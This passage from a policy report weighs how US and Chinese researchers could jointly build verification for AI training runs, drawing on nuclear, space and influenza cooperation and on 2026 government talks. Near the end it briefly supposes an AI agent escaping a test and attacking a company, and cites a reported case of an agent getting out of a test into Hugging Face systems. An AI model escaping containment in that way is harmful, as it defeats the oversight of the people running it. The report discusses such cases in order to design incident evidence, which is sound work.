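The exchange with China began on a similar model but lasted only about five years. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) reports that Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set it up in July 1994. It aimed to help China secure its nuclear material and to draw the country further into international arms control. American scientists offered their experience in accounting for nuclear material and monitoring agreements. In 1998 the partners demonstrated a system for these tasks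 at a civilian institute in Beijing.

The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that, during contacts with Chinese weapons scientists, visitors from a US weapons laboratory and the Department of Energy saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapon facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. What they learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests more precisely, which a Chinese security official could fairly have called a leak.

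There was also suspicion of China in the United States. In May 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox published a report alleging that China had stolen secret information about America's most advanced warheads. The report treated the laboratory exchanges as one way secrets might have reached China. The US government suspended the programme.

Marco Di Capua, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, denied that American scientists had talked to their Chinese colleagues without supervision. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, he wrote that "elaborate controls were in place at the very beginning". He thought the benefits had only just begun to appear when the programme stopped. His chapter appeared in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critical assessment from Stanford University that also disputed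 the committee's evidence on nuclear theft.

The dates support Di Capua on one point. By the committee's own account, the most serious loss it alleged, of information about the W88 warhead, happened no later than 1992, two years before the State Department asked for the exchange. This does not show that no information leaked through the exchange, and it is hard to prove that controls prevented losses. Di Capua also came from one of the laboratories being criticized.

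Los Alamos dismissed Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist, and prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secret data, though never with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge apologised to him. Many Chinese American scientists remembered the case when the China Initiative began 19 years after Lee's dismissal.

The United States and China later resumed some work on civilian nuclear security and opened a joint centre in Beijing. The United States changed its policy in 2018, as it came to believe the risks of nuclear cooperation outweighed the benefits, according to The Foreign Service Journal. China built its own dual-use export control system in the 1990s, under US pressure and with US technical help, according to the same article. China now uses that system to threaten the United States with restrictions on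 rare earths.

### Machines that answer yes or no

Later research dealt with the harder problem of how to inspect an object that the inspector may not see. The radiation from a nuclear warhead shows what the warhead contains, but a full measurement also reveals details of its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the full measurement, keeps it inside a sealed box and reports only whether the object passed.

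From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices to help the agency confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not used in new ones. The project was called the Trilateral Initiative. Detectors inside the device record gamma rays and neutrons. A computer uses these readings to determine whether the container holds plutonium, whether it is weapons-grade and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. The inspector sees the results as green or red lights. The partners drafted a model agreement and tested prototypes, but neither country ever put material under the system.

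Britain and Norway started a smaller project in 2007, with help from VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it get them. For their first big exercise, in 2009, the two countries therefore swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, Britain sent the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. They also designed and built an information barrier together, using simple electronics that both could examine.

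The main difficulty is that neither side fully trusts the measuring device. The inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green, but the host can't let the inspector take it home afterwards to check for tampering because it may have stored the secret measurement.

Random selection makes it harder for the host to cheat with a rigged device. Suppose the partners have ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one at random to use for the measurement and takes apart five of the other nine, also chosen at random. If the host has rigged one device, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it for the measurement. Rigging more devices lowers the host's chance of success, because the inspector is more likely to take one apart. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged device and doesn't take apart another is about 9% with two rigged devices and 5% with three.

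The calculation assumes that an inspector who opens a rigged device will notice the tampering. That is realistic for a simple circuit board but not for a modern AI chip with billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues therefore say that engineers still have to develop, among other things, open designs for security hardware and small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

Shavit's trusted cluster, which reruns secret training steps and reports only whether they passed, is an information barrier for AI. A failure would do more harm than in the nuclear case, because someone who stole the model's weights would have the model itself. Someone who stole a warhead's radiation measurements would learn something about its design but would still have to build a bomb.

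### Conditions that recur

| Project | Who approved it | What the partners kept back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts | Governments, through the Geneva conference | Each country's judgement of what an event was | Basis of today's seismic network |
| Private seismic stations | Soviet leadership; US government tolerated it | Yields of nuclear tests | Stations that Congress later funded |
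| Joint Verification Experiment | Both governments | Bomb designs; the results, from the public | Treaty protocol and ratification |
| US–Russian laboratories | Both governments | Weapon designs | Better security for nuclear material |
| US–Chinese laboratories | Both governments | Weapon designs | A demonstration, then suspension |
| Trilateral Initiative | Both governments and the UN's nuclear agency | Full radiation measurements | Prototypes that nobody used in an agreement |
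| UK–Norway Initiative | Both governments | All real weapons information | Jointly built prototype |

No project went ahead against the wishes of a government that held the secrets. Even the private stations needed the Soviet leadership's consent, and the US government's reluctance kept Soviet seismologists away from the Nevada sites. The three universities in the example project can start without such consent because their toy model contains no secrets, but they would need it to test the method on a leading developer's model.

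The partners also usually knew exactly what they were trying to measure. Two hostile governments can work on determining whether an explosion was larger than 150 kilotons without agreeing about anything else. The Chinese exchange had broader aims, such as drawing China into arms control, so its success was harder to demonstrate when Congress asked what the United States had gained. A joint AI project that produced a measured false alarm rate would be easier to defend than one meant to improve relations.

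The Chinese exchange had security controls from the start, but these did not protect anyone from the political scandal. Few people outside the laboratories knew how the controls worked, and the scientists had to explain them once it had broken. Before they begin, partners in an AI project would do well to publish their rules on what they share.

These conditions come from a few projects that were successful or notorious enough for people to write about them. Nobody has compared those projects with a full list of the ones that governments refused, so the conditions are better treated as sensible precautions than as a guarantee of success. The station at Obninsk had a narrow purpose and the approval of both governments, but it still failed because of an invasion.

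The record also offers less precedent for building tools together than it seems to. In 1988 the two sides jointly tested methods that each had already developed. Britain and Norway did build a device together, but they are allies. The Group of Scientific Experts comes closest to what Bucknall and colleagues have in mind, although its members were designing a network of ordinary scientific instruments and did not need to look inside anyone's secret equipment.

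### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear tests are much easier to verify from abroad than AI training. Instruments all over the world detect a 150-kiloton explosion, whether or not the country responsible cooperates. The United States could already measure Soviet tests from outside the Soviet Union, and joint work improved the measurements. A data centre gives off heat and draws power, but from a distance a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one. Joint AI research would therefore have to supply most of the basic ability to verify, which makes it both more valuable and harder than the nuclear work was.

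Governments also owned the weapons laboratories, so once Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on an experiment, their scientists could admit each other to the test sites. AI is developed mainly by private companies, which Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls a departure from earlier strategic technologies such as nuclear weapons and space exploration. A US president who wanted to let Chinese inspectors into a leading developer's data centre would need the company's consent or a law requiring access. The company would worry about its American competitors as well as Beijing.

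The physics was also mature. The rock under Nevada does not change, so a correction that scientists measured once stayed valid for decades. Chipmakers release new designs every year or two, and developers keep changing how they train models, so partners on AI verification would have to keep recalibrating. The Group of Scientific Experts needed twenty years, which would be far too long for AI verification. Some of the work would last, though, because the mathematics of random sampling is the same for every chip.

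A limit may be perfectly verified and still fail to reduce the danger. A cap of 150 kilotons directly restricts what people worried about, the testing of very large bombs. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that it is safe, and that choosing rules that reduce the danger is a separate problem. Better training methods could let a developer stay under a compute limit and still produce a dangerous model. Nuclear negotiators had a milder version of this problem, since weapons designers learned to predict the yield of a large bomb from smaller tests.

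AI researchers can repeat and publish their comparisons more easily than the nuclear partners could. Each nuclear comparison required exploding a bomb, and in 1988 the partners made one at each site and kept the results secret. The three universities can rerun the same segment of training as often as they like, on both kinds of chip, and publish thousands of comparisons for anyone to repeat.

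## Safety research between rivals in space and infectious disease

In most of the nuclear cases, rivals tested equipment that each side had already developed. American and Soviet space engineers went further in the 1970s by designing a docking system together, and each country then built its own half. Influenza laboratories have shared virus samples internationally since the 1950s, but governments and scientists have argued over who profits from the samples and which results are safe to publish.

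### A docking system built in two countries

The Apollo–Soyuz Test Project joined an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit in July 1975. President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had signed a space agreement in May 1972. Both countries would develop compatible docking systems so that either could rescue the other's crew, according to a US government document in the Ford Library.

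Before the first talks in Moscow in 1970, American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence staff told NASA's engineers that the Soviets would talk at length and then refuse to cooperate, according to Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project.

Earlier spacecraft docked by pushing a probe on one ship into a cone on the other, so two ships with the same part could not join. The engineers wanted either ship to be able to take the active role, so each would carry a ring with metal guides. The active ship would extend its ring, absorb the shock of contact, latch on and pull the ships together until their seals met.

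When the two teams met in Moscow in November 1971, their designs were already similar, according to Apollo Explorer. NASA wanted four guides and eight hydraulic shock absorbers, because the most likely fault was a leak that made one absorber collapse. The Soviet designer, Vladimir Syromyatnikov, wanted three guides and fewer absorbers, because his electromechanical ones were more likely to jam. The teams started from the Soviet design because the Soviets had already invested heavily in it. They used an American design for the latches that made first contact and a Soviet one for the latches that locked the ships together.

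For the Apollo-Soyuz docking system, the United States and the Soviet Union could each build the kind of shock absorber they knew, as long as it absorbed the required force. Swan's *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System* describes the arrangement from the American contractor's side. Bilingual documents set out the dimensions and loads where the ships touched, and engineers from both countries checked the content and the translation. Each country designed the hardware behind that surface independently.

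The partners divided the tests in the same way. They jointly tested anything that affected the interface, and each tested the rest at home. Together they tested scale models in Moscow, seals in California and full-size systems in Houston, then checked the flight units against each other in Moscow. The ships docked twice in orbit, and each took the active role once.

Even an interface reveals something about the equipment behind it. The Soviet engineers had to explain that a docking system wider than 1.3 metres would not fit under their rocket's nose cover. Caldwell Johnson, a NASA designer, concluded that letters and occasional meetings were too slow, and that the main designers needed to meet often, with authority to decide on the spot. American and Chinese engineers would struggle to work like that under today's visa and travel rules.

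The mission's rescue purpose helped to justify it, but it went ahead because the leaders of both countries had approved it. That approval ended in 1982, when President Reagan let the space agreement lapse after the Polish government imposed martial law. A later version of the mission's docking design connected American shuttles to the Russian space station Mir from 1995.

### INTELSAT's shared service

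INTELSAT, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964, gave its members a communications service without teaching them to build every part of it. Members paid for a share of the satellites and built ground stations on their own territory, which let them carry telephone calls and television across the world. The organisation bought the satellites and arranged the launches, relying mainly on American companies and rockets.

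This division made sense for security. A country that can launch satellites is close to being able to launch long-range missiles, while a ground station only sends and receives signals. American and British engineers therefore trained people from many countries to build and run ground stations. The stations still had some military value. In 1972 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling ground station equipment to China because it would improve the Chinese army's communications. China joined INTELSAT five years later.

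The United States also discouraged its allies from building competing systems. When France and West Germany asked NASA to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, the US government insisted on limits to the satellites' commercial use. The dispute strengthened the European case for an independent rocket, which became Ariane. Members may accept a service for a while and still want the technology behind it, especially if the supplier restricts how they can use the service.

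INTELSAT is weaker evidence about rivals than Apollo–Soyuz, because the Soviet Union stayed out until 1991 and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik. But the two superpowers used INTELSAT for one safety purpose, the hotline between Washington and Moscow. In 1971 they agreed to move the hotline onto two satellite links, one through INTELSAT and one through a Soviet system. Each country needed only ground stations to use the other's satellites. The links began working in 1978.

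### The Wolf Amendment

Since 2011 US law has made a project like Apollo–Soyuz with China almost impossible. Frank Wolf, the Republican chair of the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, was a prominent critic of China's human rights record and feared that China would steal American technology. Charles Bolden, who led NASA from 2009 to 2017, recalled in Secure World Foundation's *10 Years of the Wolf Amendment* (2021) that Wolf had told him not to visit China. Bolden went anyway, on President Obama's instructions, to see whether Chinese astronauts could work on the International Space Station. Wolf then wrote the ban into NASA's spending law.

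Congress has renewed the Wolf Amendment every year, most recently in January 2026, and stopgap laws like the current one usually keep such conditions in force. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also may not pay to host official Chinese visitors.

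The first version of the law, in April 2011, allowed exceptions only if Congress passed another law. Congress later added a second route, which requires NASA to consult the FBI and certify that an activity poses no risk of giving China technology or data with implications for national or economic security. NASA must also certify that nobody will knowingly deal with officials directly involved in human rights violations. It has to send Congress the agenda, main participants, place and time at least 30 days before the activity. The law contains no separate exception for safety.

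NASA's restrictions do allow multilateral work. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* tells researchers that NASA money cannot support a paper whose authors are all from US and Chinese institutions, but generally can if authors from a third country take part. The restrictions depend on affiliation rather than nationality, so a Chinese student enrolled at Northwestern may work on a NASA project. The Singaporean university's participation would make the example project's joint paper acceptable under NASA's rules, but not under the rule OMB has proposed for all federal grants. The US university still could not sign an agreement with its Chinese partner to obtain unpublished data.

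### What NASA approved

NASA has made fewer than 50 certifications since 2011, or about three a year, including those for conferences and meetings, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space*, published in May 2026. Bolden and later press reports describe several of the exchanges NASA took to Congress.

| Exchange | What the partners shared | Result |
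|---|---|---|
| Air traffic safety | Advice on managing flights and ground movements | NASA worked with Chinese aviation authorities |
| China's first robotic moon landing, 2013 | NASA's landing site data and images | China landed a rover |
| Himalayan glaciers | Scientific observations | American and Chinese scientists worked together |
| Mars orbits, 2021 | Positions and paths of spacecraft | Each side could assess the risk of collision |
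| Chang'e-5 moon samples, 2023 | Rock and soil | NASA gave permission, but the loan talks failed |

The Mars exchange had the clearest safety purpose. China's Tianwen-1 entered orbit in February 2021 and then changed course several times. SpaceNews reported that China had published little about its path, so NASA's engineers could not easily predict close approaches to their own spacecraft. China's space agency confirmed that it held working-level meetings with NASA from January to March, according to Click2Houston's *US, China consulted on safety as their crafts headed to Mars* (2021). The agencies needed to exchange only orbital and similar data, which reveal little about how to build a spacecraft.

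NASA's permission was not enough for one US researcher to study China's moon samples with NASA money. In November 2023 NASA certified that researchers it funded could apply to borrow material from China's Chang'e-5 mission, SpaceNews reported. The two space agencies then failed to agree on the terms of the loan. Timothy Glotch of Stony Brook University told Inside Outer Space that he therefore could not use NASA money for the work. China lent his group a sample anyway, on condition that the research was privately funded, according to Live Science's *China is sharing priceless moon samples with international partners*.

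In June 2024, a Chinese space official said the obstacle to cooperation came from the Wolf Amendment (PBS's *China says U.S. should 'remove obstacles' to allow scientists of all nations* (2024)). The Mars case suggests that Chinese secrecy was also an obstacle, because no American law stopped China from publishing its spacecraft's orbit.

### Two separate space programmes

China has since landed on the far side of the moon, brought back lunar samples, put a rover on Mars and built its own space station, Tiangong. It is planning a lunar research station with its own group of partners, while the United States leads the rival Artemis programme.

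In *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025), Dan Hart, a space executive who favours repeal, argues that exclusion strengthened China's resolve to build a competing station. Dean Cheng, an analyst of Chinese security policy, replies that China's plan for a station dates from 1992. Cheng is right that the law, passed in 2011, cannot have caused the plan. It might have made the station a higher priority, but neither Hart nor Cheng offers evidence that could measure this. Both agree that no American policy could have stopped China from becoming a space power.

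They also disagree about whether cooperation can improve relations. Hart points to Apollo–Soyuz, which the superpowers negotiated during the Cold War. Cheng thinks that cooperation in space usually follows better relations, and notes that the International Space Station came after the Soviet collapse. Apollo–Soyuz took place during a thaw, so it supports Cheng's view more than Hart allows. Cheng also warns that China's army runs much of its space programme, so a purely civilian partner is hard to find.

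Bolden thinks the law did little to limit work outside human spaceflight, but Hart describes civil space contact between the countries as close to zero. The small number of certifications fits Hart's account better. Officials also went further than the law required. When NASA's Ames Research Center excluded Chinese scientists from a conference in 2013, Wolf himself objected that he had not intended this. Bolden later said, "We overreacted." Slow visa decisions sometimes made Chinese participants miss visits that NASA had already cleared with Congress.

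Some scientists may not have fully complied with the law. The Select Committee found hundreds of papers since 2015 that acknowledged NASA support and appeared to have only American and Chinese authors, and it treats them as potential violations. Its initial search found more than 2,000 papers, but it acknowledges that some authors had only used public NASA data. It seems that the ban did not end ordinary joint science and that NASA rarely checked. NASA has since set up a research security office, so the law may become more restrictive in practice even if its wording does not change.

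The separation also makes astronauts less safe. In November 2025, damage to a window made a Chinese capsule unsafe for its crew, who had to return in the next crew's ship. China's Shenzhou and SpaceX's Dragon use different docking mechanisms, as The Space Review notes, and making them compatible would raise concerns about technology transfer. Fifty years after Apollo–Soyuz, neither China nor the United States can easily rescue the other's astronauts. The Wolf Amendment's requirement of 30 days' notice would also be impractical in an emergency. The amendment does not cover the US military, which regularly warns China about possible collisions in Earth orbit.

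### Influenza viruses for vaccines

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its influenza network in 1952. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients and send some of the viruses to larger centres, including one in Atlanta and one in Beijing. Scientists there compare the viruses, and twice a year the WHO recommends which strains vaccines should protect against. Countries share viruses, test materials and results, while companies keep their manufacturing methods private.

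The system nearly broke down over fairness. By early 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, had stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and feared that Indonesians would not be able to afford it.

Governments reached a settlement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, in May 2011. Laboratories now send influenza viruses with pandemic potential under standard contracts, so partners do not have to negotiate a new agreement for each sample. In return for using the network, manufacturers pay towards its running costs and promise the WHO a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic.

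Governments created this channel out of concern for safety, but they did not always use it. In August 2018 the New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, another dangerous bird flu, from the United States for more than a year. The framework gave the WHO no power to compel delivery.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that modified H5N1 viruses could spread between ferrets, which researchers use to study human influenza. The US government had helped fund both studies. Supporters argued that the findings would help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, while critics feared that the findings would help someone cause a pandemic.

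In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Under this plan, officials would give those details only to people with a legitimate need. The next month, leading influenza researchers paused this kind of research for about a year.

The compromise failed because nobody could find a workable way to distribute the details. Health laboratories in many countries had a reasonable claim to them, and details shared that widely would probably leak. The American work could also have lost its fundamental research exclusion if its results were restricted, and sending them to a foreign laboratory would then have required an export licence.

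A WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The US board then reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

The Dutch government, however, treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of controlled technology, because the journal was in the United States. He applied for a licence under protest and received one. In 2013 a Dutch court agreed that he had needed it, since the work did not qualify for the European exemption for basic scientific research. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence. The public health purpose of the work may have helped Fouchier get the licence, but it did not exempt him from applying.

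### US limits on foreign partners since 2025

American policy on infectious disease has since come to depend more on which country a partner is in. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed its restricted databases to institutions in China and five other countries. In May an executive order directed agencies to stop funding research in "countries of concern" such as China, or in countries without adequate oversight, if it could make pathogens more dangerous.

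NIH also stopped US universities from passing part of a new grant to a foreign partner as a subaward, saying it could not track the money well enough. Under the replacement system, the foreign partner receives its own award, linked to the American one. The change applied to partners in allied and rival countries, whatever the research subject. NIH made a partial exception for existing studies with human participants, who might have been harmed if the money had suddenly stopped.

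The United States also left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The government initially told its disease control agency to stop communicating with the WHO, but American experts still joined the February 2025 meeting on influenza vaccines online. The exceptions covered people already in a trial and a decision that vaccine makers needed within weeks. The case for such an exception is weaker for research that addresses a future danger, as AI verification research does.

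### What these cases add to the nuclear ones

The nuclear partners protected their secrets with sealed boxes and devices that blocked unwanted signals. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers needed much less protection, because they specified only the interface between their systems. The three universities in the example project could likewise agree on a format for training records and a tolerance for rounding differences, write their recording software separately, and jointly test only whether the records can be compared.

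This would make the software compatible but not trustworthy. Both crews wanted the docking to succeed, whereas a verification tool has to work when one side is trying to cheat. The partners would still need the methods used in nuclear verification, such as random selection and mutual inspection, before a government could rely on the result.

Judging by INTELSAT, a neutral data centre could offer verification as a service without giving every member advanced chips. However, the members would have to trust whoever ran it, and some would eventually want their own. As in the influenza network, a partner who supplies the raw material would also expect a share of the benefit. If the Chinese university provided records from Chinese chips and the Americans kept the finished tool, the university would have good reason to stop sharing them.

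Governments approved the main nuclear projects as a whole, but under the Wolf Amendment NASA has to seek permission for each activity, and its officials have seldom done so. An exception for AI verification would probably achieve more if it covered a defined class of work in advance, such as exchanging records from toy models. The H5N1 dispute is another reason to agree beforehand on how to handle sensitive findings, because the researchers had finished their experiments before anyone discovered there was no practical way to share only part of the results.

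## How joint AI verification research is organised now

American and Chinese experts meet regularly to discuss AI safety, and since September 2026 their governments have had an official dialogue too. These channels have produced joint statements, reviews of research and a glossary, but no published experiment, code or tested hardware for verification. Researchers who want to build something together still have to make their own arrangements.

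### Statements, reviews and a glossary

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent AI scientists from China and Western countries. According to China Focus, five have taken place since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and helping to develop weapons. A treaty based on these red lines would need a way to check that developers respect them, but the participants left that to later research.

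The Venice statement of September 2024 called for international funds to support research on AI safety and verification, including methods that might one day let a state check another's declarations of large training runs. The example project would work on similar methods, but the statement provided no money for such work.

After a conference in Singapore in April 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It describes some verification methods as work that competitors could share, because they would gain little advantage from keeping it to themselves. Bucknall and colleagues reached the same judgement. These are expert opinions that no joint project has tested yet.

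The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews published research. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) says it has more than 100 expert authors. The report divides the risks of advanced AI into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Xiao has suggested organising the official US-China talks around these categories so that the two governments would not have to negotiate their own.

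The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has met 12 times, with delegations of nearly 40 experts. Its main product is a glossary of American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, last updated in January 2026. Verification needs this work on definitions because two countries that define a training run differently will disagree about what they have to declare. China Focus notes that the definitions have no route into official US standards, and proposes that experts from the dialogues work with designated contacts at NIST and at TC260, a Chinese standards committee. The example project could use the same contacts to promote a common format for training records.

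On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai. They compared how their countries regulate the most advanced models and discussed international coordination. Such comparisons are useful for learning what each country's developers already have to report, but they are policy research, and the meeting produced no verification tool.

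Most of these meetings are Track II dialogues, talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments. They are often private, so some technical work on verification may have gone unreported. The working code that researchers have published came from outside these meetings. Liu and Sharma, for example, built their recorder of training steps to make machine learning papers more trustworthy. The international network of AI institutes has tested models jointly, but without China.

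### The 2026 government talks

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The two governments did not hold official talks on AI again for more than two years.

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again to hold a dialogue on AI. China Focus had warned earlier that year that an official framework might not emerge under this US administration. The first session took place in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

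During Xi's state visit later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists both. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

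On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the official agenda closest to verification, but sharing methods would not in itself let either country check that the other had tested its models as it said.

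Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for overall relations between their countries. The account does not mention a new session of the AI dialogue or any progress on the incident channel.

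Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

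The summit gave the talks political support, but the governments have not announced a verification project, a budget or an exemption for researchers. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls also remain unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). On the day of the meeting, the US government tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips.

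The incident channel could still give verification researchers a practical problem to work on. Suppose China reports that an AI agent has escaped from a test and accidentally attacked an American company. Xiao warns that governments that distrust each other may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack, so the United States would want evidence that the attack was accidental. A signed log of the agent's actions might provide some, and researchers could develop one using invented incidents. Xiao cites a similar reported case, in which an OpenAI agent got out of a test and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an open Chinese model helped to contain it.

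### Five ways to arrange the technical work

Researchers can arrange joint work on verification in at least five ways, and can combine several of them. The table shows what each would mean for the example project as of 6 December 2026, using the earlier figure of $150,000 per researcher per year.

| Arrangement | What it permits | Restriction that still applies | Main cost | What it cannot test |
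|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication only | Anyone can recompute the published records | Chinese secrecy law; US conditions on some encryption software | $450,000 for one researcher at each university for a year | Secret hardware, models or data |
| Separate development to a shared specification | Agreement on formats and tolerances | Funders may count the agreement as collaboration | $2.7 million for three teams over three years | Whether a partner's version has a hidden flaw |
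| Host in a third country | A neutral verifier and meeting place | US chip licences and grant conditions; Chinese travel approval | About $500,000 extra for 16 chips | What else runs in a partner's data centre |
| Toy models and non-sensitive chips | Sharing of code, data and checkpoints | Funding bans that depend on the partner | Staff time and very little compute | Training on thousands of chips |
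| Work that both governments authorise | Tests on leading models and sealed equipment | Licences, secrecy law and the developers' consent | $60 million for 2,000 chips, plus negotiations | Anything that either government refuses to show |

**Open publication** can support joint experiments between US and Chinese groups. The US university could train the toy model, publish hashes of the whole record and use numbers from a later public lottery to select 300 segments. It would then publish the checkpoints at the start and end of each segment, up to 720 gigabytes in total. A Chinese group could download them, recompute the segments on Chinese chips and publish the differences.

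The two groups would have measured how far genuine results differ between their chips, which is the example project's main question. They would not have signed an agreement or exchanged unpublished material. But the US group would depend on someone in China choosing to do the work, and neither group could easily ask the other about a strange result. If they planned the experiment together, a funder might consider them to be collaborating.

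With a shared specification, the partners could agree on the record format, the number of segments and the tolerance, then write their software separately. The Apollo–Soyuz engineers did much the same with their docking system. Working this way avoids most export problems because the partners don't need to exchange unpublished code. Funding rules are a bigger obstacle, because the proposed White House rule covers agreements and NSF's ban might too.

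An international standards body might be a safer place to agree on the specification. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents to find common ground. They recommend discussing technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing in existing or new bodies. A US group could then follow a public standard without making an agreement with a Chinese university, although standards can take years to write.

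**A host in a third country** would help most with trust and travel. In the example project, the Singaporean university would recompute both partners' records, which would not take much equipment. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The university could also rent a few chips from a US-owned data centre, which would avoid the licence needed to import them.

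The host can check only the records it receives, so it could not detect a second, undeclared training run.

**Toy models** make the work easy to share and require little computing power. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment). If each of the run's million updates uses 10,000 tokens, a model with 100 million weights would need about 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations. One H100 could do this in less than a day, even at a tenth of its top speed.

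The toy run is far smaller than the runs that governments might want to limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for training above 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup>, which is about 170,000 times the size of the toy run. The partners could make their experiment more realistic by having one team secretly falsify part of its record, but they would still learn little about problems that appear only when thousands of chips work together.

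Using a harmless model also does not lift the funding bans on listed partners.

Testing a method on a leading developer's model probably requires government authorisation. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its most advanced models, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. It later lifted the order for one, Fable 5, but as of July still limited the other, Mythos 5, to approved US users. A university therefore cannot count on including such a model in a joint test, even though no entry on the US control list specifically covers model weights.

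With official support, each government could coordinate the licences and exemptions that a larger test needs. The developer would still have to agree, and officials could cancel the project after an unrelated dispute. They might also keep the results secret, as the US government did after the 1988 nuclear experiment. The example project would then give the two governments better evidence but leave everyone else with less.

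For a first project, the best combination is probably a toy model, a shared specification and a verifier in Singapore, with all the results published. If new funding rules made this impossible, the universities could fall back on open publication and still measure the difference between their chips. They would need both governments' support only for the next stage, which would use a real developer's model.

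### What RAND, Brookings and Tsinghua scholars propose

RAND prefers to avoid technical cooperation and instead suggests talks on subjects such as red lines and how to run a safety institute. It also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. In January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of it, while US policymakers were still debating how to do it.

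RAND argues from history that experts need to know each other before their governments need them to cooperate. Earlier contact helped the United States share nuclear safety devices with the Soviet Union, and the lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This also seems a good argument for some technical contact on verification, because engineers who have discussed only risk management will not know how each other's equipment behaves when their governments need a working check.

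MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, propose adding more technical content to official talks. Specialists from government agencies would regularly compare their methods for testing models and for reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of AI to make weapons. Neither side would make concessions in return. The proposal would keep export controls out of the talks, but the governments held their first session during trade negotiations, where that is harder to do.

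Xiao, at Tsinghua, proposes a joint technical working group to discuss evaluation methods, testing before release and incident reporting. Agencies in each country would also name emergency contacts. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and acknowledges that the Chinese government had not publicly set out its own agenda. The working group would be the most suitable official host for the example project, although Xiao does not specifically propose research on verification.

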